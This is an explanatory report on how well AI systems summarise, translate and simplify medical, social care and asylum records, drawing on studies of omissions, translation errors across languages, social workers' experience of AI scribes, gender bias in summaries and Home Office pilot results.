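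This measure suits short summaries badly, as the physicians' results show. Seven physicians summarised 13 of the patients and scored 0.05 on average, meaning they mentioned about one finding in twenty. They scored far below every model, including Gemma 3, most likely because they wrote the kind of brief summary that doctors usually write. The UCSF reviewers, who counted what they thought was missing, found fewer than two omissions per AI summary, while the rates in *Synthetic Hospital* amount to between eight and twelve. The patients and models were different, but most of that gap probably comes from the standard for what counts as an omission. Software that searches for omissions would face the same difficulty, because it too needs a list of what belongs in the summary.

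The benchmark is still useful for comparing models with each other, and another part of it tests more directly whether they can select what a particular reader needs. Park and colleagues asked for summaries for a named specialty, such as cardiology, and counted the relevant findings that were missing and the irrelevant ones that were included. The models omitted between 47% and 79% of the relevant findings. Opus 4.6 omitted the fewest but included more irrelevant material than most. Llama 4 Scout included the least irrelevant material but had the most omissions.

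For some specialties, the patient had no relevant problem, and the right answer was to say so. GPT-5.3 did that only 40% of the time, and the best model, DeepSeek V3.2, did it 71% of the time. Flaws in the list are less likely to explain this result. A summary that presents unrelated findings as heart problems wastes a cardiologist's time at best.

Models also did worse when they had to find the material themselves. GPT-5.3 scored 0.34 when it received the relevant parts of the chart, but 0.14 when it had to search the record system step by step. Part of the drop comes from sessions that produced no usable answer and were scored as zero. Long records may require this kind of search, so a test that supplies the relevant material could overstate how well a model will do in a hospital.

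Testing summaries on the people who use them would be more informative. Researchers could give GPs only the summary, ask what they would do next, and then show them the full record. An omission would matter if seeing the missing information changed the GP's decision.

### Errors already in the record

All these comparisons use the record as the standard of truth. If the record lists an allergy that the patient doesn't have, a summary that repeats it counts as accurate, and one that leaves it out may be marked down for an omission. These error rates therefore don't measure how many false statements reach the reader from the record itself.

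Clinicians know that records contain such statements. Those interviewed for *Copy Tools in the Electronic Health Record* all agreed that copying text can introduce or perpetuate errors. Some admitted forgetting to update copied text, especially when they were busy.

A study in *The Lancet Digital Health* tested whether models can detect false statements in medical text. Physicians took real discharge notes and added one false recommendation to each. Mount Sinai's *Can Medical AI Lie?* gives the example of advice to drink cold milk for bleeding from an inflamed esophagus. The researchers asked 20 models to identify anything medically wrong or made up in these notes, in health myths from Reddit, and in short invented cases. Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the models accepted 46.1% of the false statements in discharge notes but only 8.9% of those from Reddit.

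The researchers conclude that models tend to trust confident clinical language. In support of this, models accepted a statement more often when told that a senior clinician had confirmed it, and almost 20 percentage points less often when told that many people supported it. But the two sets of falsehoods came from different sources. Many popular health myths have been publicly debunked, so the models may have recognised some of them, whereas physicians had made up the advice in the notes.

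Models also differed greatly in how often they accepted false statements. GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, accepted 10.6% of them, while a small version of Gemma 3 accepted more than 60%. Special training on medical text did not reliably lower the rate. The 46.1% average is therefore a poor guide to any particular product, and a hospital would need to test the model it plans to use.

The experiment did not involve writing summaries. A model summarising a note is usually not told to look for errors, so it might pass on more of them than these results suggest. It might also leave out the false line for lack of space. Liu and colleagues did use summaries in their planted-diagnosis experiment, and some of the false diagnoses appeared in them.

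The two experiments planted different kinds of error. Good medical knowledge is enough to reject cold milk as a treatment for bleeding, but not to reject an invented diagnosis that is medically plausible. To catch the invented diagnosis, a model would have to find another entry that contradicts it, or someone would have to ask the patient. Stronger models should therefore get better at spotting bad advice more easily than at spotting false facts about a person.

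Suppose a patient arrives at hospital with swollen ankles, and a doctor writes "possible heart failure". A heart scan the next day is normal, but the team keeps copying the first assessment forward, so the suspicion appears in six notes and the scan result in one. An AI system may give the suspicion more weight because it is repeated, and include it in the summary without the scan result. The GP then adds heart failure to the patient's list of conditions. At the next admission, another AI summary draws on that list and reports a history of heart failure. The GP's list and the new summary now seem to confirm each other, although both are based on the first doctor's suspicion.

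Any of these steps can drop the word "possible" from the diagnosis. *A prebill control plane for record integrity* warns that condensing a record can remove doubt, timing and severity. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the models almost always kept the doubt, so it may be more likely to be lost in the GP's list, especially if the list has no place for an unconfirmed diagnosis.

An AI system could also break the chain of copying by reading every note, which a doctor with ten minutes cannot do, and reporting that the scan contradicts the diagnosis. *Synthetic Hospital* contains no contradictions of this kind, so its scores don't measure how often current models would notice one. The links to source notes in the Stanford tool, and now in Epic's, help a doctor check where a statement came from. But if the link leads to the sixth copy, the doctor still has to trace the text back to the first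 night's note to learn that it was a guess.

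## Can AI put a medical record into another language or into plain words?

Unlike a summary, which should leave out most of the record, a translation should keep all of it. Translation errors are therefore easier to define, since a translation that drops a dose is wrong for every reader. But they are harder to notice, because people who use a translation can rarely read both versions.

Most research on translated records deals with discharge instructions, the written advice that patients take home from hospital. Martos, Fields and colleagues (2025) point out in *Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence vs Professionally Translated Discharge Instructions* that a professional translation commonly takes several days, and by then the patient has usually gone home. Wu, Mackey and colleagues (2026), in *Assessment of Artificial Intelligence-based Translation Tools for Emergency Department Discharge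 Instructions*, cite a study in which only 8% of patients who preferred a language other than English received their instructions in it. So the alternative to an AI translation is often instructions in English rather than a professional translation.

### One system, four languages

Martos and colleagues compared human and machine translations of 34 sets of instructions that Seattle Children's Hospital had given to families between May 2023 and May 2024. Professional translators and Microsoft's Azure AI Translator each translated every set into Spanish, Vietnamese, Simplified Chinese and Somali. The researchers divided the instructions into 148 sections of about 30 to 80 words. Other professional translators then scored the sections without knowing whether a person or the software had translated them, and the same person always scored both versions of a section.

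One score, from 1 to 5, measured how much harm an error could do. A 1 meant the error could harm the patient, a 2 that it could make care worse, and a 3 that it could delay care. The researchers called errors with any of these three scores clinically impactful.

| Language | Sections with an impactful error: AI | Professional | Whole instructions with one: AI | Professional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
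| Spanish | 7% | 7% | 24% | 12% |
| Vietnamese | 41% | 14% | 82% | 38% |
| Simplified Chinese | 52% | 20% | 88% | 59% |
| Somali | 92% | 13% | 97% | 32% |

The rates for whole instructions are higher because each set had just over four sections on average. In Spanish, the AI did about as well as the professionals, although its sentences read less smoothly. The gap for whole Spanish instructions, eight sets against four, could easily be chance. In Somali, only 12 of the 148 AI-translated sections were free of impactful errors.

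The researchers counted, for example, a translation that told families to check that the "test tube" was in the right place before each feed. The original referred to a nasogastric tube, which carries food through the nose to the stomach. They also counted one that warned of "changes in poetry" after surgery instead of changes in sensation. They did not count one that turned lethargy into excessive sleeping, because its effect on care was unclear.

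More than half of the professionals' Chinese instructions contained an impactful error, which is worse than many hospitals would expect. The scorers may have been strict, but a hospital that pays for human translation still can't assume the text is safe.

The scorers may sometimes have recognised the AI's style and marked it down, but that could hardly explain a gap of 92% to 13%. Comparisons between languages are less reliable than comparisons within one, because different people scored each language and a Vietnamese scorer may have been more forgiving than a Chinese one.

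### Why Somali came out worst

Translation software learns from texts that exist in both languages, and far fewer good ones exist for Somali than for Spanish. Software also tends to do worse between languages with very different sentence structures, such as English and Chinese, which may be why Chinese did badly despite having so many speakers.

To improve the translations, the hospital supplied 1,917 of its own translated leaflets in Spanish, 433 in Vietnamese and 216 in Chinese. Microsoft had not enabled this option for Somali. Bilingual staff compared the results on two sets of instructions per language and found that the leaflets had improved only the Vietnamese, so the lack of them probably explains little of the Somali result.

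The original English can also cause translation errors. In *Beyond translation*, Kokorelias, Metersky and colleagues (2026) describe a study by Kong and others in which ChatGPT-4 and Google Translate each translated more than 90% of sentences correctly into Spanish and Chinese. For Russian, the figures were about 89% and 80%. Russian is widely spoken, and Kokorelias and colleagues blame the doctors' sentences, which had many clauses and unusual uses of words. But if the same sentences were translated more accurately into Spanish, the English cannot be the whole explanation.

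Kong's Chinese error rate is far lower than Seattle's partly because Kong counted sentences and Seattle counted sections. If one sentence in ten contains an error, about a third of four-sentence sections will have at least one. That is still lower than Seattle's 52%, which came from a different system and different scorers.

### Tests of large language models

Azure AI Translator is a neural machine translation system, built only to translate. An LLM learns from all kinds of text, and translation is one of many tasks it can do. The Seattle hospital also briefly tried an LLM, but its language staff preferred the specialised system, and its technical leaders worried that an LLM would invent things. The 92% figure is therefore weak evidence about LLMs.

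The LLM results in Spanish are very good. In *Evaluating Spanish Translations of Emergency Department Discharge Instructions* (Carreras Tartak, Brewster and colleagues, 2026), Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated 100 sets of instructions that doctors in Boston wrote in the second half of 2024. Two Spanish-speaking physicians and two certified interpreters rated the translations. Average scores ranged from 4.8 to 5.0 out of 5, and only one translation scored low enough to need a second look, because a reviewer objected to *conmoción cerebral* for "concussion". The team decided the term was acceptable, one of several that Spanish speakers use.

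A hundred acceptable translations do not prove that Claude never produces an unacceptable one. If 3% of its translations were unacceptable, a random sample of 100 would still contain none about one time in twenty. At a hospital that issues 10,000 Spanish instructions a year, 3% would be 300 unacceptable translations. The study also didn't include human translations for comparison, so it can't show whether Claude did better or worse than a professional.

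Wu and colleagues tested less common languages, but on only four short sets of instructions. In September 2024, they translated these with the public versions of ChatGPT-4, Microsoft Copilot and Google Translate. One professional translator per language judged the results. Copilot and Google Translate each produced something potentially harmful in two of the four Albanian translations and one of the four Brazilian Portuguese translations. ChatGPT-4 produced nothing harmful. Abbreviations caused many of the problems, because the tools mistranslated them or left them unexplained. Doctors could avoid this by writing the words out.

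None of the three tools made a harmful error in Vietnamese, whereas Azure AI Translator made impactful errors in 41% of Vietnamese sections. The difference may reflect better software, but the instructions were also short, at 65 to 109 words, and the researchers had written and polished them for the test, whereas the Seattle texts were ones that families had received.

All of these systems are at least a year old, and LLMs have improved a great deal since. The gap in Spanish had more or less closed by 2024. Whether newer models have closed it in Somali needs to be measured, and a hospital with many Somali patients should want to see the result before it sends out any AI translations.

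### What the doctor can check

A doctor who reads no Chinese can try to check a Chinese translation by using the software to translate it back into English and comparing the result with the original. This method, called back-translation, takes one click in most translation apps, but specialists in machine translation have long criticised it.

The main weakness of back-translation is that translating the text back into English can hide an error. Suppose the English reads "Take one tablet once a day", and the software leaves "once" untranslated in the Spanish sentence, where *once* means eleven. If the software leaves the word alone again when translating back, the doctor reads "once a day" and approves an instruction that tells the patient to take eleven.

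Back-translation can also add errors. If "concussion" was correctly translated into Spanish as *conmoción cerebral* but came back as "brain commotion", a doctor might reject the good translation. Kokorelias and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that, for some non-European languages, back-translated text kept only 36% to 76% of the original meaning. These figures don't show how much of the loss occurred in the first translation and how much in the back-translation.

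Back-translation is still useful. *Physician Detection of Clinical Harm in Machine Translation* (Mehandru, Agrawal and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment with 65 physicians who knew no Chinese. Each physician saw 28 sentences from real discharge instructions with Google's Chinese translations, and decided whether they would give each translation to a patient. They first decided without help. Then 35 of them saw back-translations, and the other 30 saw the result from quality estimation software, which predicts how good a translation is by comparing it with the source.

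The group with the software's verdicts made better decisions overall when the researchers weighted each decision by the physician's confidence, but the group with back-translations was better at catching the most dangerous errors. One translation, which bilingual physicians rated as life-threatening, amounted to "Your diagnosis is seizure of seizure" followed by a garbled list of epilepsy drugs. An English reader can see at once that this is wrong. The quality software gives only a general verdict, and of nine translations that could do moderate or worse harm, it labeled two as preserving the original meaning.

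The researchers had chosen difficult sentences, so the physicians were checking translations in which errors were common. In ordinary use, most translations would be fine and physicians' attention might drift. In an earlier experiment that Mehandru and colleagues cite, people used back-translation to help book a hotel in a language they did not know. Back-translation made them much more confident but did not improve their messages.

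*Should I Share this Translation?* (2025) separates translations that are safe to share as they are from those that need a bilingual reviewer first, and tests whether highlighted errors or back-translations help people tell them apart. A doctor then only has to recognise that a translation needs review, and can leave any corrections to the reviewer.

Patients can judge only how the translation reads. Nonsense such as "changes in poetry" at least warns them that something is wrong. The Somali translations in Seattle averaged only 2.1 out of 5 for fluency, so many families would have noticed a problem. A more fluent system would remove that warning, and patients could not tell from the wording that a dose was wrong.

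### Post-editing and the American rule

A translator can check the accuracy of a machine translation, which neither the doctor nor the patient can do. In post-editing, the translator compares the machine's draft with the source, sentence by sentence. Light post-editing aims only for an accurate, clear text, while full post-editing should make it as good as a fresh human translation.

Researchers often measure the work involved with the human-targeted translation edit rate:

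edit rate = number of edits ÷ number of words in the corrected text

An edit adds, removes, replaces or moves text. The edit rate is a fair guide to how much work a draft needs, but a poor guide to how dangerous its errors are. For example, the instruction about the nasogastric tube has 16 words in English, and replacing "test" with "nasogastric" counts as one edit. The rate is 1 ÷ 16, or about 6%, which would normally suggest a good draft.

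How much time post-editing saves depends on the language. With a system like the one in Seattle, a translator would find an impactful error in about 1 out of 15 Spanish sections but in 11 out of 12 Somali sections, where translating from scratch might be quicker. Martos and colleagues had no data on how long either method took.

In the United States, a federal regulation requires a qualified human translator to review a machine translation if the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, if accuracy is essential, or if the source contains complex, non-literal or technical language. The regulation implements Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act of 2010, which forbids discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. Martos and colleagues cited official guidance on the rule in August 2025, and Wu and colleagues still described it as a requirement in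 April 2026.

The rule applies if any one of the three conditions is met, so it covers nearly every discharge instruction. It makes no exception for languages that the software translates well. Even a careful doctor who relies on back-translation would not satisfy the rule unless they were also a qualified translator.

Kokorelias and colleagues in Toronto propose a more lenient approach, with checks that depend on risk. In their scheme, appointment notices need only a basic check. For routine discharge instructions, a clinician or other staff member should verify the translation, with a bilingual check "if feasible". They want a professional interpreter for discussions of consent, complex diagnoses, mental health and the end of life.

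The American rule protects patients from bad translations, but if no translator is free that evening, the family may leave with only English instructions or none at all. The lenient approach gives them a translation, but judging by the Seattle figures, one in Somali would probably contain an error that matters. A sensible compromise would be to relax the review requirement for each language once tests on a hospital's own documents show that the software translates it well enough. The evidence for Spanish may already justify checking a sample instead of every page, though the current rule does not allow that.

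### Live interpreting

Nobody can review a spoken translation before the patient hears it. The two best recent tests reached rather different results.

*Google Translate Voice App vs. Qualified Interpreters* (Feinberg, Lee-Laminack and colleagues, 2026) compared the two on 14 passages that doctors had spoken in real appointments, including every "um" and false start. In early 2026, a researcher read the passages aloud to the Google Translate app, which translated them into six languages. Trained interpreters worked from the original recordings. Professional translators then translated both sets back into English, and a clinician who did not know which version was which judged whether the errors mattered.

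The app's version was clinically wrong in 28 of 84 cases (33.3%), and the interpreters' in 4 (4.8%). The app got 2 of 14 passages wrong in Spanish, 2 in Vietnamese, 7 in Swahili and 8 in Burmese. It changed one doctor's phrase from "Every morning even if you don't have a headache" to "If you don't have a headache every morning". A patient who followed the changed version might skip a medicine they should take daily.

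The test passages averaged 78.5 words, which made them harder for the app than the short, plain sentences a doctor can use when knowingly speaking through a machine. The translators who put the speech back into English may also have made some of the errors. The human score depends on very few interpreters. The Amharic interpreter made three of their four errors, and Feinberg and colleagues warn against generalising from any of the interpreters.

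LingualAI, an app that the University of Texas Health Science Center at Houston built for its own clinics, came much closer to matching human interpreters. In *Evaluating LingualAI* (Singh, Jaimes Garcia and colleagues, 2026), nine bilingual clinicians rated recordings of three ear, nose and throat appointments that were scripted for actors and interpreted between English and Spanish.

 The app and the certified interpreters worked from the same 33 scripted lines.

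On a five-point scale, the interpreters scored 0.13 points higher than the app for meaning and 0.07 higher for terminology, differences within the margin the researchers had set in advance as too small to matter. The interpreters were clearly better on clarity, by half a point, and on fluency, by more than a point. The app paused in odd places, and its reassuring sentences sounded mechanical. The clinicians may have recognised the synthetic voice and marked it down. But the team was testing its own institution's product, in one of the easiest language pairs and without clinic noise.

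In both studies, the interpreter could not interrupt to ask a question or notice when a patient nodded without understanding. Doctors are not good at noticing this themselves. In a study of translation apps that Feinberg and colleagues cite, health professionals thought they had achieved their aims in more than 80% of consultations but were satisfied with the communication in only 54%.

### When there is no interpreter

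AI interpreting looks better when the alternative is no professional interpreter. *Prevalence of Professional Interpreter Use in Emergency Departments* reports that cost is a major barrier to using interpreters. According to *Breaking the language barrier*, Ireland has no national standards for interpreting in healthcare, and hospitals there often rely on relatives, friends or Google Translate. A relative may soften a diagnosis or not know the word for it, and a child should not have to translate one.

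In interviews for *Caregiver and Pediatric Clinician Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence for Language Services*, parents and other carers imagined using AI to fill these gaps in the evenings and at weekends, or for quick questions that did not seem worth finding an interpreter for. One Russian speaker wanted to use it to talk to the nurses.

Emerson (2026), in the December Irish Times column *Lost in translation*, calls AI translation a good news story and reasons that if it can work in an emergency department, it can work in most places. The column's keywords include St James's Hospital in Dublin, which was looking for such a tool that summer. Mc Donagh (2026), in *St James's Hospital seeking tech solution after hiring interpreters 9,382 times last year*, reports from the hospital's procurement documents that it booked interpreters 9,382 times in 2025, most often for Ukrainian. The hospital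 wanted a tool that staff could use immediately when they urgently needed to make themselves understood, and for quick questions about a patient's history in short appointments.

Those documents set out what the hospital wanted to buy and contain no results, so they can't support the claim that AI translation works in an emergency department. Better evidence may come from Melbourne, where Monash Health began testing a live translation tool from Heidi, the scribe company, in 2026. Lagonsin (2026), in *Monash Health trials Heidi AI translation in hospitals*, reports that the trial covers ten languages and that 45% of the health service's patients speak a language other than English at home.

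Working conditions can keep human interpreters from doing their best. LanguageLine, the world's largest interpreting company, introduced AI software in 2025 to schedule its employees' shifts. Several employees told Truthout that they now had as little as 15 seconds between calls, down from a few minutes. Karolina Yermak, who interprets Russian, said that by the end of the day "your brain is so fried that you make mistakes". In a union survey of 161 workers, most reported high levels of burnout.

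The union is trying to organise these workers, so the unhappiest may have been more likely to answer the survey. LanguageLine says the median gap between calls was two minutes and 15 seconds in the first half of 2026, and blames the erratic schedules mainly on federal budget cuts and the immigration crackdown. Nobody in the dispute has measured the interpreters' errors. But the interpreters in Feinberg's test had only 14 short passages to translate, and someone on their fiftieth call of the day may not do as well.

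LanguageLine has also begun to send simpler calls to AI interpreters, which it says frees people for more demanding work. This fits the advice to keep humans for serious conversations, but it also means an interpreter could take a call about a cancer diagnosis and then one about a dying baby, with no routine call in between.

### Into plain words

A patient may be unable to follow a record even in their own language. Here AI has an obvious use.

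In *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*, Han and three Stanford colleagues tested plain-language summaries of the notes of 50 children with heart conditions in intensive care. In July 2025, they gave GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, the doctors' assessments and plans from two consecutive days. They asked it for a six- to eight-sentence explanation of what had changed, at the reading level of an American 11- to 14-year-old. Two parents of heart patients and two children's heart specialists rated each summary and could refer to the original notes.

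The parents liked the summaries more than the doctors did. On a four-point scale, the parents gave them 3.36 for readability and between 3.25 and 3.36 on three questions about helpfulness. The doctors gave 2.97 for how helpful a summary would be to a family, 3.19 for accuracy and 3.04 for completeness. They often thought a summary needed some revision.

The doctors and parents were judging different things, so comparing them doesn't establish that the doctors underrate what families need, though Han leans toward that view. None of the parents had a medical background, so they would probably have liked a clear, reassuring sentence even if it got the treatment wrong. They were also reading about other people's children. A parent at the bedside might care more about what the summary left out, or might be too frightened to take in any of it.

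The summaries also missed their target. They came out at a grade level of 10.6, suitable for someone of about 16, on the Flesch-Kincaid scale:

grade = 0.39 × (words ÷ sentences) + 11.8 × (syllables ÷ words) − 15.59

Long sentences and long words raise the reading grade. Heart operations and drugs have long names, so it is hard to reach a low grade without leaving them out. These parents coped, but they were more comfortable with LLMs than the doctors were, and some came from an advocacy group. Parents who find reading harder might not have coped.

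A text can have a low grade and still be false. "You have nerve damage" (four words, five syllables) gets a grade of 0.7, and "You have no nerve damage" (five words, six syllables) gets 0.5. The two grades are almost the same, but the patient in England whose letter lost its "null" received the wrong statement.

Kokorelias and colleagues recommend teach-back, in which the clinician asks the patient to explain the instructions in their own words. This tests what the patient has understood, whichever text they read. If the patient speaks another language, someone has to interpret the answer. If one AI translates both the instructions and the answer, it could make the same mistake in both directions, as can happen in back-translation.

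### Patients who ask a chatbot

Patients can copy a letter or test result into a chatbot and ask what it means, without waiting for a hospital to offer a plain version. Han reports that patients and families increasingly do this, and that systematic studies of it remain rare.

The Stanford results do not apply directly to patients who use AI on their own. The Stanford doctors chose the relevant parts of the notes and wrote one careful instruction for every case. A patient might paste in half a letter, or ask a leading question such as "Does this mean the cancer is back?" But patients can also ask as many follow-up questions as they like, at any hour, and use a stronger model than GPT-4o mini.

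Privacy is another difference. Kokorelias and colleagues want hospitals to use only approved, secure tools for patients' information. Patients may share their own records with anyone they choose, but might not realise where the information goes.

The chatbot also has only what the patient gives it, whereas a doctor explaining a letter can open the file and check the original scan report. Given only the letter that wrongly reported demyelination, a chatbot could have explained the disease accurately and kindly, but the patient would not have learned that the scan had ruled it out.

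## What happens when AI summarises social care and asylum records?

Social care files and asylum interviews consist largely of people's accounts of past events, and these accounts often conflict. A mother and a teacher may explain the same bruise differently, and an official may doubt a refugee's whole story. A doctor who doubts a note can often examine the patient again or repeat a test, but nobody can repeat the events described in these records. A fair summary therefore has to record who said what and how sure they were.

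The wording of these records can also affect decisions about a person's liberty, family or safety. Newcastle City Council uses an AI scribe called Magic Notes in adult social care, and says the notes inform decisions including care planning and assessments. Other social care records help courts decide whether children stay with their parents. An asylum summary may influence whether someone gets protection or must return to the country they fled.

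The person an AI draft describes may never see it. Illingworth (2026) points out in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that asylum claimants in the UK can correct the record of their interview but cannot see the AI summary of it. Adults who were in care as children sometimes ask for their files, but by then nobody may remember the conversation that a note records.

### What social workers say about AI scribes

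In February 2026, the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British research body, published *Scribe and prejudice?*, a study of AI scribes in social work. Its researchers interviewed people across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland between spring and autumn 2025. The law firm Browne Jacobson, in *AI transcription in social work records* (2026), says they interviewed 39 social workers, plus senior staff. But Oliver Bruff, who presented the study in the CELCIS webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, gave 39 as the total number of interviews. Most were with social workers who had used the tools, and the rest were with managers and technical experts.

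Most of the social workers said the tools saved time. Some had halved the time they spent writing documents, which could free several hours a week, while others saved only two or three minutes at a time. Some could work roughly nine to five for the first time in years. Several felt more present in meetings because they no longer had to take notes, and one used the time she saved to ask children about their day at school. Neurodivergent staff found the tools especially helpful.

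Stephen Morgan, who runs social work services in Dumfries and Galloway, told the same webinar that a pilot there had saved staff up to nine hours a week on average. Before the pilot, staff working with children and families had been doing about nine hours of unpaid overtime a week. Morgan has not used the saved time to give staff more cases, though he knows some other areas have.

The social workers also described serious mistakes. One scribe wrote that a person had shown signs of suicidal thoughts, though nobody had mentioned any in the conversation. The social worker noticed and deleted the passage before the note went into the council's system. Other drafts contained the wrong names. CASCAIDr (2026), an organisation that advises on social care law, adds that some tools misheard accents and dialects.

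Some complaints were about emphasis and language rather than invented facts. One draft mentioned the weather or the family's pets when the social worker wanted it to focus on how much the parents' arguments distressed a child. Another social worker called the language her tool used about children "horrific" and spent a lot of time replacing it. Social workers try to write in a way that treats the child as a person, partly because the child may read the file one day, but LLMs learn from many kinds of text that don't do this.

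The time people spent checking drafts varied as much as the time they saved. Some skimmed a draft for about two minutes, looking for glaring errors, and then pasted it into the system. Others spent up to an hour, according to CASCAIDr. *Scribe and prejudice?* (Parker, 2026), an article by one of the institute's associate directors, mentions reviews that took hours. A few people went through the text line by line and saved no time.

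There was also no agreement about when to use the tools. Some councils banned them from statutory work, such as assessments that the law requires, while others allowed them if the social worker reviewed the text and the person consented. Some police forces prohibited AI recording in joint meetings about children. Social workers often made their own rules. Several avoided the tools with people who had paranoia or schizophrenia, and some worried about using them with children who had bad memories of recorded police interviews.

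### What interviews can and cannot establish

Interviews are a good way to find out that a problem exists and how people deal with it. A social worker's report of deleting an invented account of suicidal thoughts is strong evidence that AI scribes can produce one. The interviews also revealed the disagreement about checking, which a count of errors in finished notes would have missed.

The interviews can't provide an error rate, because nobody compared a sample of notes with the recordings. Social workers could describe only the errors they had noticed, and they probably remember an invented suicide risk better than uneventful notes. Bruff said that the frequency of errors is hard to establish because councils mostly evaluate how much time the tools save. The interviewees were confident that they had caught the errors in their own drafts, but some had seen what looked like AI errors in the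 records of colleagues who were probably just as confident.

The study also doesn't show whether AI scribes make social care records worse. Parker thinks that, used responsibly, they might produce notes at least as good as an overstretched social worker's. In an earlier evaluation, staff who used Magic Notes reported saving time but also found inaccuracies and unwarranted assumptions in its summaries, according to Community Care's *AI tool improves direct work in adult social care despite accuracy concerns*. Beam, which makes Magic Notes, commissioned that evaluation.

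The people in the records have been consulted less. In *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools*, Meers, Leishman and Salter (2026) asked carers in England to read about an assessment of someone's care needs. Each carer was randomly given one of three versions: the social worker took notes by hand, an AI scribe wrote a summary that the social worker then checked, or an AI scribe wrote a summary and no check was mentioned. Carers judged the process much less fair in the version that did not mention a check.

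When the AI version was checked, they rated it above handwritten notes for transparency and for giving enough information for a fair decision. They rated it lower for privacy and for treating the person as more than a case. However, they were judging a story that mentioned the check in a single line, and they might have been less reassured if they had known that a check could take two minutes.

### The same record for a man and a woman

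Parker warns that a social worker may find a slight but persistent gender bias harder to spot than a false statement. Rickman (2025) measured such a bias in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, using real records that a London council kept between 2010 and 2020, each a short description of an older person's care needs.

Rickman, a researcher at the London School of Economics, had Meta's Llama 3 rewrite each description to change only the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith is an 87 year old, white British woman" became "Mr Smith is an 87 year old, white British man". He left out records that described domestic violence and records that would not make sense after the change, such as those that mentioned a mastectomy. Software then compared the two versions sentence by sentence, and he discarded any pair whose word counts differed, which left 617 pairs.

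Four models summarised both versions of every record at six maximum lengths, producing 29,616 summaries. Two, Llama 3 and Google's Gemma, came out in 2024. Rickman used small versions of both that could run on the secure computer holding the records. The other two, BART and T5, date from 2019 and served as a baseline.

Llama 3's summaries showed no significant differences between men and women on any measure. Those from BART and T5 showed some, and Gemma's showed the most. The table shows how many times certain terms appeared in Gemma's summaries.

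| Terms in Gemma's summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Physical health terms | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Mental health terms | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| "Unable" | 276 | 373 |
| "Complex" | 105 | 167 |
| "Disabled" | 1 | 18 |
| "Despite" | 753 | 478 |
| "Text" | 5,042 | 2,726 |

The differences in health terms are small, about 5% for physical health and 8% for mental health. The summaries also differed in other wording. Gemma often began a woman's summary with "The text describes", but began a man's by describing him directly. It also wrote more often of women than of men that they were managing "despite" their problems.

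In one pair of summaries, an 84-year-old man had "a complex medical history, no care package and poor mobility", while a woman with the same record was "independent and able to maintain her personal care", despite her limitations. In another, the man went to hospital after a fall and was treated for delirium, a chest infection and Covid-19, which the woman's summary reduced to "subsequent health complications". A single pair proves little, because changing any word in a record might change the summary. The totals, which cover thousands of summaries, are better evidence.

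To check whether the models had invented illnesses, Rickman also searched the summaries for 54 medical terms. Across all four models, he found only 18 cases in which a summary contained a term that was not in the record. So Gemma was mostly leaving out women's problems or describing them vaguely, and it would have scored very well in an audit that looked only for invented diagnoses.

Nobody has tested whether these summaries would lead a council to give women less care. A manager might read the full record, and an assessor would normally meet the person. Rickman thinks it would be optimistic to expect a meeting to completely undo the first impression a summary gives. That seems right, especially where managers use summaries to decide whom to see first.

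The results apply to particular models, which are now old. When the results came out, Google replied that Gemma was already in its third generation, according to Digital Watch's *AI tools risk gender bias in women's health care*, and a fourth has followed. Evidence from other tasks suggests the problem was common in earlier models. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review from 2025, found gender bias in 15 of the 16 studies that looked for it. For example, GPT-3.5 used more words for assertiveness and achievement in recommendation letters for men. But those studies mostly tested older models too, and researchers may be more likely to publish when they find bias.

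Llama 3's clean result doesn't mean it is unbiased elsewhere. Rickman cites a study in which it showed more gender bias than other models when summarising Wikipedia content. He has published his code, so a council or supplier could repeat the test with the model its product uses now.

### Summaries of asylum interviews

An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more. The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, has built a tool called Asylum Case Summarisation that uses an LLM to condense the transcript for the official deciding the claim. The ministry's own assessment, *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), covers two eight-week pilots in 2024.

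In May and June, 60 decision-makers used the tool and 15 worked without it. In September and October, 45 used it and 15 did not. The participants came from two offices that were available to take part, and they logged 334 cases with the tool and 95 without. Technical specialists checked each summary before anyone used it and removed the 9% they judged inaccurate or incomplete. Officials handled those cases in the usual way.

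Decision-makers using the tool reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster on average, a saving of 32%, which implies that a review normally took about 72 minutes. Some saved very little time because the summaries did not show where in the transcript each point came from. The designers had left out these references to keep the pilot simple.

The evaluation also reports that 23% of users were not fully confident in the summaries. Critics often repeat this figure, but only 26 people answered the survey, so it represents about six of them. The second survey got six replies, and the Home Office left it out of the analysis.

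In a sample of decisions, quality was similar with and without the tool. Outcomes for the most common nationality did not differ significantly either, but there were too few cases to test other groups properly. None of the officials interviewed felt that the summaries had influenced their decisions, but this is weak reassurance because people often don't notice what has influenced them.

More importantly, all of these results come from summaries that specialists had already screened. They don't show how much time the tool would save, or how good the decisions would be, if officials also received the bad 9%. The Home Office called for the tool's limitations to be fixed before a full rollout, and for a full evaluation afterwards.

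The tool went into operation on April 27, 2026. The next day, the minister Norris said in a parliamentary answer, *Asylum* (2026), that it is only an aid and that officials must read all the evidence before deciding a claim. It isn't obvious how the tool saves time if officials must still read everything. An official who already knows the gist may read a transcript faster, but may also skim the parts the summary leaves out.

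### Checks after the rollout

The Home Office has since checked some of the summaries in live use. Specialists sampled 203 between April and July 2026 and failed 22% at a first assessment, according to *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* from EIN, an immigration law network. At a second stage, they examined 56 and failed 30.

The meaning of the second figure depends on how the specialists chose the 56 summaries. If they were rechecking doubtful summaries from the first stage, the 30 failures are 15% of the whole sample, which is how Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation, counts them. If the 56 were a fresh sample, more than half failed.

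Even 15% is well above the pilot's 9%. But the tool may not have become less accurate. The rate would also rise if specialists had begun to fail summaries for smaller faults, and Open Rights Group could not establish what counted as a failure. The sample covers only about 0.3% of an estimated 70,000 cases. If it is representative and each case had a summary, roughly 10,000 to 15,000 summaries would have failed in those four months, and nobody would have checked most of them before use.

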